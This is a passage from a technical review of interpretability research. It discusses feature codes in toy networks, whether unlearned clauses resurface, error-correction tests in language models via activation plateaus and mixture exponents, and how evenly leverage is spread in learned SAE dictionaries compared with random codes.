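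This method requires knowing which direction in the network's input represents each variable. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, mixed the variables with a matrix before the layer they studied. The layer's raw weights showed no visible structure, and the codes appeared only when the weights were multiplied by that matrix. In a language model, the corresponding matrix is unknown.

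### Missing codes and overlapping codes

A network of fixed size can hold only a limited number of codes, and some clauses end up without one. Adler and colleagues found that training error rose with the share of clauses that had no code. The overlap they measured between codes did not explain why training failed, even though interference is an obvious possible cause when codes share neurons.

Other evidence suggests that overlap does matter. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) split each neuron of a trained network into several and divided its weights among them, keeping the total number of weights the same. For formulas with 60 variables, this reduced the average cosine similarity between neurons from 0.28 to about 0.14, whether the weights were divided by clause or at random. Splitting also improved performance, but the improvement could come from the extra neurons, which give the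 network more places to put codes, rather than from the reduced overlap.

Bebchuk and Shavit followed the codes through training and found a possible way to reconcile these results. The final codes mostly grew from places where the initial weights were already close to the right pattern. Many other places also started close, since about 31% of random sign patterns are at most one sign away from 4P. Training turned only some of these places into codes, and those that did not become codes were concentrated on crowded neurons. If overlap does harm by preventing codes from forming, measuring the overlap between surviving codes would miss much of that harm.

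Which neurons carry a code seems to matter little. In one example, Bebchuk and Shavit kept only the largest 25% of a trained network's weights, which reduced its accuracy from 0.978 to 0.725 and left it with fewer codes. They then reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained them. Accuracy rose to 0.963, although many of the codes were in different places. The sparse code for ReLU functions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found also worked with other lists of codewords.

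### Checking whether a clause has really gone

If codes describe what a network has learned, they should reveal it even when the network's outputs don't. Kodama and colleagues tested this with three methods for making a network unlearn one clause. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method subtracts the weight changes that extra training on the clause would produce. Distillation trains another network to imitate the first, using only data without the clause.

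They tuned all three methods until the network never detected the clause. They then trained the network further, only on the other clauses, and checked whether it detected at least 80% of cases of the forgotten clause within 60 epochs.

| Method | Change in the clause's weights at positive neurons (cosine distance) | Runs in which the clause returned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% |
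| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% |

After gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the clause's weights still pointed in almost the same direction as before, and the clause often returned when the network was trained on new data that did not include it. The weights also moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during forgetting, which random drift would not do.

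This is good evidence that the clause was still in the weights, but it supports the theory of codes less directly. Cosine distance compares the weights with their earlier values rather than with a 4P pattern, so a researcher could have made the same prediction without knowing about codes. The figure for distillation is also hard to interpret, because a newly trained network would probably put its codes on different neurons, and even a clause it had learned well could have a distance near 1.

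### A dense circuit for every pair

Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task, in which the AND of every pair of inputs must be readable from one layer. Most of the networks had 100 inputs, three active at a time, and 1,000 neurons to represent the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs. A second layer, trained along with the first, served as the linear readout. Hänni and colleagues had proposed a sparse design for this task, in which each neuron connects to a small random subset of the inputs.

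In the trained networks, by contrast, each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. No weight was close to zero, so every neuron responded to every input. For any pair of inputs, a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to their weights on a and b. The table shows each class's output with a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs.

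| Class | Weights on a and b | Share of neurons | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As in a random layer, subtracting the opposite-sign classes (B1 and B2) from the same-sign classes (A and C) gives the AND of a and b, and noise from other active inputs averages out. For every pair of inputs, each neuron belongs to one of the four classes, so it contributes to all 4,950 outputs.

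Newgas checked this explanation by plotting each neuron's two input weights against its readout weight for the pair. The four classes appeared as four corners, and class C had larger readout weights than class A, as expected for a class with fewer neurons. The circuit also appeared in networks with enough neurons to give every pair its own, so it wasn't just a response to a shortage of neurons. It did depend on sparsity. With ten or more active inputs, some networks added a and b, and in others the first layer stayed near its random starting values.

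Newgas argues that training prefers the dense circuit because it averages over more neurons. In the sparse design, the share of inputs each neuron connects to shrinks as the layer grows, so for a fixed number of active inputs, the dense circuit has less noise in a large enough layer. But this doesn't explain the result at the size tested. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the sparse design gives a connection probability of at least 0.67, which isn't sparse. If each neuron connects to 10% of the inputs, Newgas's approximate formulas give the sparse circuit less than a third of the dense circuit's variance, although they ignore the sparse circuit's upward bias.

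Newgas's other explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours spreading a computation over many small ones. This seems more likely, and training without the penalty would test it. The two weight values may not matter much, since the frozen random layer described earlier worked similarly.

The difference from the formula networks probably comes from the task. A formula makes a few groups of inputs special, so a network benefits from putting each group's inputs on the same neurons, but there are no such groups when every pair matters equally. Counting signs would be misleading in the dense circuit because any two inputs have positive weights at about 56% of the neurons, so they would appear to share a code.

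### Name pairs that cancel out

Another study trained a network to recognise eight famous athletes from one first name and one last name. "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" were valid, but "Peyton Ruth" was not. Each valid pair is in effect a two-input clause.

The researchers first designed a solution with six neurons. It gives each athlete a binary number as a code, with one neuron for each possible value of each bit. Each code therefore uses three neurons, and each neuron appears in the codes of four athletes. The name Babe Ruth switches on all three neurons in his code, but the mixed name Peyton Ruth switches on only the two that Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. Doubling the number of athletes adds only two neurons, so 64 athletes need 12.

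They then trained a six-neuron network to see whether it would find this solution. A couple of its neurons did work roughly like the designed ones. The others formed pairs that used a different method. In its simplest form, this method gives each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score:

- Babe is +1 and Ruth is −1, so Babe Ruth adds up to 0.
- Peyton is +2 and Manning is −2, so Peyton Manning also adds up to 0.
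- Peyton Ruth adds up to 1.

One neuron computes ReLU(total) and the other ReLU(−total). Both stay off for a valid pair, and exactly one switches on for an invalid pair. Two neurons can handle any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a name. The network doesn't use superposition, because it places all the names along a single line and only checks whether two of them cancel.

The cancelling method has two drawbacks that a neuron count doesn't reveal. It gives the same output for every valid pair, so later layers would get no information about which athlete the network had recognised. It also needs precise weights. Randomly changing them by about 10% lowered the network's accuracy, although further training restored it. With 64 athletes and scores from 1 to 64, a 10% error in the largest score would be 6.4, enough to span several neighbouring scores.

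The researchers confirmed that cancellation is enough by building a two-neuron network that uses nothing else. The signs of the weights alone would not explain how it works, because Peyton has a positive weight and Ruth a negative one, just like Babe and Ruth. Only the sizes of the weights show which pair is valid.

### Treating a predicted code as a hypothesis

In all three cases, theory suggested what to look for but didn't reliably predict what training would produce. So when a code would solve the task, we can only hypothesize that a trained network uses it. Low error on the task can't confirm the hypothesis, because quite different weights can give the same outputs.

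The researchers used different methods to test their hypotheses against the weights. Adler and colleagues compared sign patterns with those in random networks and checked whether clauses without codes were associated with errors. Newgas compared the readout weights with the weights that the four classes require. The name-pair researchers looked for the solution they had designed in the trained neurons and found that it accounted for only some of them.

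Editing the weights would test feature channel coding more directly. Reversing the signs of one clause's weights on the neurons in its code should stop the network from detecting that clause but still let it detect most of the others. The same edit on other neurons should do much less damage. In Newgas's dense circuit, by contrast, no small set of neurons should be essential to any one pair.

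## A test for error correction in language models

Hänni and colleagues designed networks that use correction layers to stop interference from building up. Language models may need something similar if they also compute in superposition. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for the effects of such correction by disturbing activations and measuring how much later layers changed. They found a small, consistent effect of the predicted kind, but other mechanisms could also produce it.

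### Why feature directions should be more sensitive

Interference spreads thinly over many features, while a real signal is concentrated in a few. A network that corrects errors should therefore damp a disturbance in an arbitrary direction more than an equally large disturbance along a feature's direction.

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 100 equally active features and an activation vector of length 1, so each active feature has a readout of about 0.1. A disturbance of length 0.3 in a random direction changes a typical readout by 0.3/√4,096, or about 0.005, and a threshold of 0.05 removes almost all such changes. The same disturbance along the direction of one inactive feature raises that feature's readout to 0.3, three times that of an active feature, so later layers should respond.

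This is a prediction, not a theorem, because Hänni and colleagues did not prove that every network computing in superposition must correct errors. The 50-neuron network described earlier shares its neurons without any correction layer, though it has only one layer in which errors could arise.

### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activation vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The model's output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. An activation plateau is the region around a real activation where the output barely changes.

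Plateaus come from training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found none in randomly initialised models. The boundaries between plateaus became sharper with more training and in larger models. Moving from one text's activation to another's typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the way. A plateau is therefore much larger than a region in which the same neurons stay active.

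Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect to particular parts of GPT-2 Large. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of the neuron layers fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. This fits the theory, in which the neuron layers correct errors.

Still, plateaus alone are weak evidence, as Hänni and colleagues said of the GPT-2 result. A well-trained model should give similar answers to slightly different inputs, with or without superposition. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that activations assembled from SAE columns have no plateaus like those around real ones, which the theory doesn't obviously predict. Either SAE columns differ from the model's features in some important way, or a plateau requires more than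 a plausible set of features.

Testing the prediction about directions requires a fair comparison between them, which is difficult. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to movement towards another real activation than towards a random vector. But in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that the comparison was flawed because the directions involved subtracting the original activation, which by itself tends to change the output more. Heimersheim then became less confident in the earlier result. Lee and Heimersheim proposed new baselines, including the difference between two unrelated real activations, and the 2026 study includes a control of this kind.

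### Rotating towards one direction, then two

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare each direction with mixtures of that direction and another. For each pair, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record the activation vector a at the last token of a five-token text, at layer 2 of the model. Do this for 30 texts.
2. Rotate a by an angle α towards a direction u, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to a. The new vector, cos(α)a + sin(α)‖a‖u, has the same length as a.
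3. Put the rotated vector back into the model and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. Take the median over the 30 texts.
4. Find the smallest angle at which this movement exceeds a threshold. This is the plateau-breaking angle.
5. Repeat the measurement for mixtures of two perpendicular directions, u = cos(φ)u₁ + sin(φ)u₂, with φ between 0 and 90 degrees.

The threshold is half the largest movement that the less effective direction can produce, so both directions will reach it.

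If the pure directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂, and a mixture breaks it at α, the researchers fit the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

Dividing by sin α₁ and sin α₂ removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, so the exponent depends only on how the mixtures compare with the pure directions. For directions representing wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% away from the fitted curve.

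### Why p = 2 privileges no direction

Suppose two perpendicular directions each break the plateau at size 1, where size means sin α after the rescaling. An equal mixture of size r has a component of r/√2 along each. With p = 2, the plateau breaks when

(r/√2)² + (r/√2)² = r² = 1,

so the mixture also breaks it at size 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the same is true of every other mixture. The responses alone would give no way to tell which two directions the researchers started with.

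With p = 3, the condition becomes 2(r/√2)³ = 1, which gives r = 1.12. The mixture has to be 12% larger than either pure direction, so the pure directions are privileged. In general, r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

| Exponent p | Size at which an equal mixture breaks the plateau |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.19 |
| no upper limit | 1.41 |

In the last case, each direction has an independent threshold, and the mixture has no effect until one of its two components reaches 1.

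Superposition is another reason to expect p above 2. A response with p = 2 is a quadratic function of the disturbance. In d dimensions it has at most d independent sensitivities, so it can't make many more than d feature directions stand out from their mixtures. Responses with higher exponents don't have this limit.

### Exponents in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature direction: contrastive, SAE and MELBO. Contrastive directions are average differences in activations between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33, covering 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages, and used the 318 pairs with a cosine below 0.1. The SAE directions were the 33 most active columns of a published SAE. MELBO searches without labels for directions that change later activations as much as possible.

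The controls were random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (PCA), and averages of 30 differences between unrelated texts (random-difference). Random-difference directions resemble the contrastive directions, except that their texts share no concept. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B and the extra size an equal mixture would need at the mean exponent.

| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra size for an equal mixture |
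|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The contrastive and SAE directions clearly differ from the controls. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, since its interval almost reaches 2. As the researchers turned contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

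They then repeated the contrastive test in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. They also disturbed Gemma at layers 5, 10 and 20, measured the response at earlier layers, halved and doubled the threshold, and took activations from Wikipedia and code. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of layer or threshold.

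But the effect is small, and a high exponent doesn't mean high sensitivity. In an earlier experiment on three of these models, *Finding features in transformers* (2026) found that the models responded much more strongly to contrastive directions than to random ones, while SAE directions, like random ones, needed much larger disturbances. The exponent doesn't reflect this difference because the fit divides out each direction's sensitivity. SAE directions can therefore have more effect than their mixtures without having an especially large effect overall, which is only part of the original prediction.

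### A toy model with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also checked their method on a small network that removes noise from its input and whose features are known. The network has 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, two of which are active. Its weights are random and sparse, and only two scaling factors are fitted to the task. Each neuron applies the function tanh³, which nearly eliminates small values. For example, an input of 0.1 gives about 0.001.

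The true feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4, rising with the number of features per neuron. In one example with 8,192 features, single features broke the plateau at a size of 4.1 to 4.3, an equal mixture at 4.7 and random directions at 5.9. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. Contrastive directions probably also match a language model's features imperfectly, so the researchers treat the exponent of 2.3 they typically found in language models as a likely lower bound.

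The toy model supports the method, but the researchers applied the disturbances to its input, where each feature has its own axis. Its features overlap only among the neurons. In a language model, features would already overlap at the layer being disturbed. The fit assumes that all features other than the two in the mixture contribute almost nothing, because their directions are nearly perpendicular to the mixture.

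That assumption could fail if there are enough features. Suppose Gemma's 3,584 dimensions held a million equally sensitive features in random directions. Each would contribute very little, but their total contribution would far exceed that of the two under test. By the researchers' response formula, a true exponent of 2.3 would then be measured as about 2.00, and a measured 2.3 would require a true exponent of about 3.4. So either the measured exponent underestimates the true one for this reason too, or the model has far fewer features this sensitive.

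### Other ways to get an exponent above 2

An exponent above 2 doesn't require superposition. Suppose two features each have a dedicated neuron that switches on at a threshold. An equal mixture has to be 1.41 times as large as a pure direction to switch on either neuron, so the exponent has no upper limit. But the features don't share neurons, so there is no interference to correct.

A quadratic response can look like p above 2 if the effects of the two directions partly cancel in later layers. If the changes they cause have a cosine of about −0.09, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect, as it would with p = 2.3. Such interactions should average out for random directions, but they might not for contrastive directions, which have related meanings. Reversing one direction in each pair would be a simple check. If the effects had been cancelling,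 they would now reinforce each other and the exponent would fall below 2, whereas a real preference for pure directions would keep it above 2 both times.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest another possibility, that real activations lie near a lower-dimensional surface and later layers pull small disturbances back towards it. This would be a kind of correction, but it need not involve fixed feature directions. Layers can also cancel one another's output for other reasons. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) describes a mechanism in five of seven model families by which a layer counteracts part of what the previous layer just added. The paper interprets this as later layers rejecting unsuitable features.

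The value of p also depends on the size of the disturbance. Any smooth network responds approximately linearly to a very small disturbance, so the squared size of the response is quadratic and p should be 2 apart from interactions. An exponent above 2 therefore describes larger disturbances. The main threshold, half of a direction's maximum effect, is well beyond the flat part of the plateau. Measuring p at increasing response sizes, starting with very small ones, would show where the preference for pure directions begins.

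The lack of known features also limits how researchers can use the test. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents, but the directions they found didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient. A later post, *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform*, uses the test to argue that the "J-lens" directions from an Anthropic paper don't align with the features of Qwen3.6-27B. That argument assumes that a feature must have an exponent above 2, which nobody has verified in a language model.

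A different measure gives mixed evidence for error correction. *In search of natural features* (Vaintrob, 2026) scored directions in GPT-2 small by how much more a layer amplifies strong signals than weak ones. SAE directions scored higher than ordinary activations, as they should if the layer removes noise from features, but they weren't local maxima of the score. A search from more than 100,000 starting points found only four maxima, associated with the word "the", spaces, continuations of words and abstract nouns. If the layer protected thousands of features separately, one might expect many more maxima.

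### What an engineered code specifies

Even the simple repetition code described earlier has known codewords, a minimum distance and a guaranteed number of errors it can correct. The experiments on language models provide no equivalent of these. The width of a plateau shows how large a disturbance can be before the output changes, but not whether the model restores a codeword, or which one.

An engineer also decides in advance what counts as an error. If a text mentions a musician in passing, the musician feature may be only weakly active, and a layer that suppresses weak activity would remove that information along with the noise. A convincing test of error correction would therefore measure whether the active features keep their values while the disturbance shrinks.

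Other neural networks do meet this standard. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) describes a designed network that stores a number as positions on several circles, a code modelled on grid cells in the brain. The network decodes the noisy positions to a number, then encodes that number again. If the decoding succeeds, this removes the error before it can spread to later steps.

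Training can also produce error correction. Deepcode is a neural network trained to send messages over a noisy channel, with feedback about what the receiver got. *Higher-order Interpretations of Deepcode, a Learned Feedback Code* (2024) explains its behaviour with a short formula. The sender's later transmissions contain scaled copies of the earlier noise, and the receiver combines them to isolate that noise and correct for it. The explanation can be this specific because the researchers knew both the message and the noise.

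### Repeated computation in modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim that deep networks learn error-correcting codes when trained to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock where 9 + 5 = 2. Trained networks place the N possible numbers on several circles. On a circle with frequency f, each step from one number to the next covers f/N of a full turn. With m frequencies, the score for a candidate answer c to a + b is roughly

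cos(2πf₁(c − a − b)/N) + … + cos(2πfₘ(c − a − b)/N).

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, so its score is m. A wrong answer may be close to the correct one on some circles, but it is unlikely to be close on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that O(log N) random frequencies are enough to separate the answers with high probability. For N = 59, their formula implies that with eight random frequencies, the correct answer has at least a 90% chance of scoring more than 2 above every other answer.

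These positions do form a code. An answer's codeword is its position on all m circles, and the squared distance between two codewords is twice the gap in their scores. In the example, any two codewords are therefore more than 2 apart, and choosing the nearest one would correct any disturbance shorter than 1.

In networks with several layers, some later neurons repeat the first layer's computation and add the result to the scores again. McCracken and colleagues interpret this repetition as a way to reduce errors. Deeper networks learned fewer frequencies but still had lower loss and larger gaps between the scores of correct and incorrect answers.

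Repetition can lower the loss without correcting any errors. If a second layer adds an exact copy of the scores, a gap of 2 between the correct answer and a wrong one becomes 4, and the wrong answer's probability relative to the correct one falls from 14% to 2%. But the ranking of the answers stays the same, and any mistake in the original scores doubles too. Repetition improves accuracy only if the copies make partly independent errors. If the errors are fully independent, averaging two copies reduces the typical error by about 30%, but it doesn't restore a codeword.

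McCracken and colleagues also tested robustness by multiplying the weights of one network by random factors. The loss stayed stable even when the factors typically changed a weight by about 25%. That shows redundancy among the neurons, but the test didn't compare networks of different depths. A better test would rescale the networks so that their score gaps were equal, then disturb the first layer's output and check whether the second layer moves the activation back towards the correct codeword. Without such evidence, "redundancy" describes what the later layers add more accurately than "error correction".

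## Learned feature dictionaries compared with random codes

Much of the theory in earlier sections treats a network's dictionary as a set of random directions. Researchers can check this assumption by comparing learned dictionaries with random codes of the same size. On average, random directions interfere about as little as any directions can, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries interfere slightly more. The differences are larger for the features that interfere most, which random codes describe poorly. Random codes are more useful as a control, because SAEs with partly random components score surprisingly well on several standard tests.

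### The lowest possible average interference

Take the n × n table of overlaps vᵢ·wⱼ from the earlier capacity proofs, with n larger than d, and scale each readout to give exactly 1 for its own feature. The entries off the diagonal are the interference. The lower limit on their average size, which those proofs used without deriving it, follows in three steps:

1. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n.
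2. If each readout is the feature's own direction, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these also add up to n. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. This total is smallest when the eigenvalues all equal n/d, so it is at least d(n/d)² = n²/d. Singular values give the same limit for any other readouts.
3. The diagonal contributes n to this total, which leaves at least n²/d − n for the n(n − 1) interference terms.

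Dividing gives the floor:

mean squared interference ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

For three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, the floor is (3 − 2)/(2 × 2) = 1/4. Each pair has a cosine of −1/2, whose square is 1/4, so this arrangement reaches the floor.

The readouts must be scaled to keep the signal fixed, because dividing every readout by ten would cut the interference in this example from 1/2 to 1/20 but also cut the signal from 1 to 1/10. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia and colleagues let an optimiser minimise interference without fixing the signal, and it shrank the readouts almost to zero.

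### Leverage and distance from the floor

Leverage measures how far a feature's direction is set apart from the rest. Consider all the ways to build wᵢ as a weighted sum of the other directions, and let C be the smallest possible sum of the squared weights. The leverage of feature i is

ℓᵢ = C/(1 + C).

The leverage of wᵢ is 1 if no combination of the other directions produces it, and close to 0 if they can produce it with only a small contribution from each. If the directions span the layer, the leverages of the n features sum to d, so the average is d/n.

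Low leverage forces interference to be high. If wᵢ is the sum of the vectors zⱼwⱼ, a readout that gives 1 for wᵢ must satisfy 1 = Σ zⱼ(vᵢ·wⱼ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared interference terms then add up to at least 1/C, which equals 1/ℓᵢ − 1. The best readout achieves this minimum.

Summing over all features gives Σ(1/ℓᵢ) − n. Since the leverages have a fixed sum, this total is smallest when they all equal d/n, where it matches the floor. Distance from the floor therefore measures how unevenly leverage is spread. Borobia and colleagues express this distance as a ratio, dividing the lowest mean squared interference a dictionary allows by the floor.

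| Directions in a plane | Leverages | Mean squared interference | Floor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 120 degrees | 2/3 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Two features on one axis, one on the other | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.33 |
| Two features on each axis | 1/2 each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The last row is a small case of an example from Borobia and colleagues. Two features with the same direction cannot be told apart, yet this dictionary is exactly at the floor because every feature has this problem to the same degree.

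Elhage and colleagues used a related measure called feature dimensionality. Shi and colleagues show that its values add up to at most d. For directions of length 1, it describes the interference when each feature is read out along its own direction, whereas leverage describes the interference with the best readout.

### Random codes already lie at the floor

Random directions all have roughly the same leverage. Borobia and colleagues drew seven random codes with the same shapes as published dictionaries, and the random codes had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. So a ratio near 1 does not show that training has found an efficient arrangement.

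The choice of readout affects this comparison. When each feature is read out along its own direction, a random code of n features in d dimensions has a mean squared interference of about 1/d, which is 1/(1 − d/n) times the floor. This factor is 2 when there are twice as many features as dimensions and 1.07 when there are 16 times as many. Borobia and colleagues measured almost exactly these values at width 128.

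### Twenty-four SAEs and sixteen weight matrices

Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 published matrices. In the main text they call all 40 SAE decoders, but their abstract and results list 24 SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M. The 24 SAEs come from Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 models. The 16 weight matrices are part of LFM2.5-350M, not an estimate of its features, and each column is the direction in which one neuron writes to the activation vector.

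All 40 matrices lie above their random controls, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The lowest and highest ratios both come from SAEs, and the median for the 24 SAEs is about 1.06. Because the ratio compares squares, typical interference is only about 3% above the floor in the median SAE and about 10% above it in the most extreme one. The layer matters more than the number of columns. Two SAEs for Qwen3-8B had ratios of 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30, while three SAEs for one Pythia layer stayed between 1.067 and 1.075, although the largest had 16 times as many columns as the smallest.

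A few features with very low leverage can matter much more in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues prove that if ℓᵢ is at most 1/2, no linear readout with a threshold can detect feature i in every combination of up to k active on-off features once

k ≥ 1 + √((n − 1)ℓᵢ/(1 − ℓᵢ)).

This is because a combination of other directions with small coefficients can then equal wᵢ. Some weighted average of activation vectors with the feature equals a weighted average of vectors without it, so no threshold can completely separate the two groups.

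The Qwen3-8B SAEs have 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. If leverage were spread evenly, each feature would have a leverage of 1/16, and the formula would guarantee failure when 68 or more features were active. For a feature with a tenth of that leverage, it would guarantee failure at 22 or more.

All 40 matrices reached guaranteed failure with 4 to 40 fewer active features than their random controls. Borobia and colleagues conclude that a random code is still safe at levels where a published dictionary already has an unreadable feature. That goes further than their proof, because the formula gives the number of active features at which failure is certain, and failure can begin with fewer. For 100 features in 50 dimensions with even leverage, the formula guarantees failure only from 11 active features, but their exact calculations for codes of this size found failures at four or five.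 A random code could also fail well below the number at which failure is guaranteed.

The paper acknowledges several other limits. The result concerns the worst feature and the worst combination of active features, which may never occur in real text. The ratio and the failure point come from the same leverages, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The paper does not test whether uneven leverage makes an SAE worse at reconstruction or at steering a model. An SAE column that never activates also affects the leverage of the others, so two SAEs that compute the same function can have different ratios.

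### SAEs trained on a random model

Uneven leverage could come from how researchers train SAEs rather than from the model. EleutherAI, a research group, published two sets of SAEs that help separate these explanations. One set covers ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, and the other the same layers of a randomly initialised copy. Both sets used the same training recipe and data.

| Dictionary | Ratio to the floor |
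|---|---|
| SAEs on the trained model | 1.0105–1.1351 |
| SAEs on the randomly initialised model | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| Random code of the same shape | 1.0001 |

SAE training by itself therefore adds only a little unevenness. The rest depends on the trained model's activations, although this evidence comes from a single pair of models. The evidence also doesn't show that the model's own features have uneven leverage. As Shi and colleagues note, an SAE can split one feature into several columns, and similar columns lower one another's leverage.

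Other measures often don't distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, SAEs for randomly initialised models had reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

### How the loss changes leverage

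To control the training, Borobia and colleagues trained small networks on the earlier task of computing more ReLU functions than there are neurons. The table compares untrained random codes with networks trained on squared error or fourth-power error, all with twice as many features as neurons. The failure point is exact here. With fewer active features than that, linear readouts with thresholds can detect every feature in every combination.

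| Neurons | Ratio, squared error | Ratio, fourth power | Ratio, random | Failure point, squared error | Failure point, fourth power | Failure point, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

The high ratios for squared error fit the earlier finding that networks trained this way learn half the functions and ignore the rest. In the 50-neuron networks, leverages ranged from 0.009 to 0.994 with squared error, but only from 0.48 to 0.52 with the fourth-power loss. These ratios aren't comparable with those for SAEs, because Borobia and colleagues had rescaled every SAE direction to length 1. They attribute the collapse under squared error to some directions being much shorter than others, and the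 rescaling removed such differences from the SAEs.

The fourth-power networks improve on random codes, but the difference in the ratio is small because both are close to 1. The improvement is clearer in the failure point, which training raises by 1.3 to 1.8 active features. This gain stops growing between 200 and 400 neurons, possibly because all the networks had the same number of training steps, which may have been too few for the largest.

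A poor probe score can reflect the fitting method instead of the code. At 400 neurons, applying a threshold to the fourth-power network's output layer reliably identified the active features with about two more active at once than the best fitted linear probe could handle. The output layer is itself linear, so the probe could in principle have matched it, but the fitting procedure failed to find those weights.

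### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used three baselines to test how well an SAE can score without learning its directions freely. The first kept the decoder directions at random values. The second let each direction move during training but required it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third fixed the encoder weights at random values and trained the decoder.

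The table gives results for one type of SAE with 73,728 columns, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probes predict labels such as sentiment or language from the most useful columns, and guessing would score 0.50. The goal of the editing test is to change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions near random start | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
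|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probe on one column | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probe on five columns | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match ordinary SAEs, and that good scores on these tests therefore don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

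The conclusion about the tests is sound, but "match" is too strong. No single baseline was close to the ordinary SAE on every measure, and the closest probe and editing scores came from different baselines. Across three layers of two models, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-column probes and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. With only three training runs per condition, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is only weak evidence that the scores are equal.

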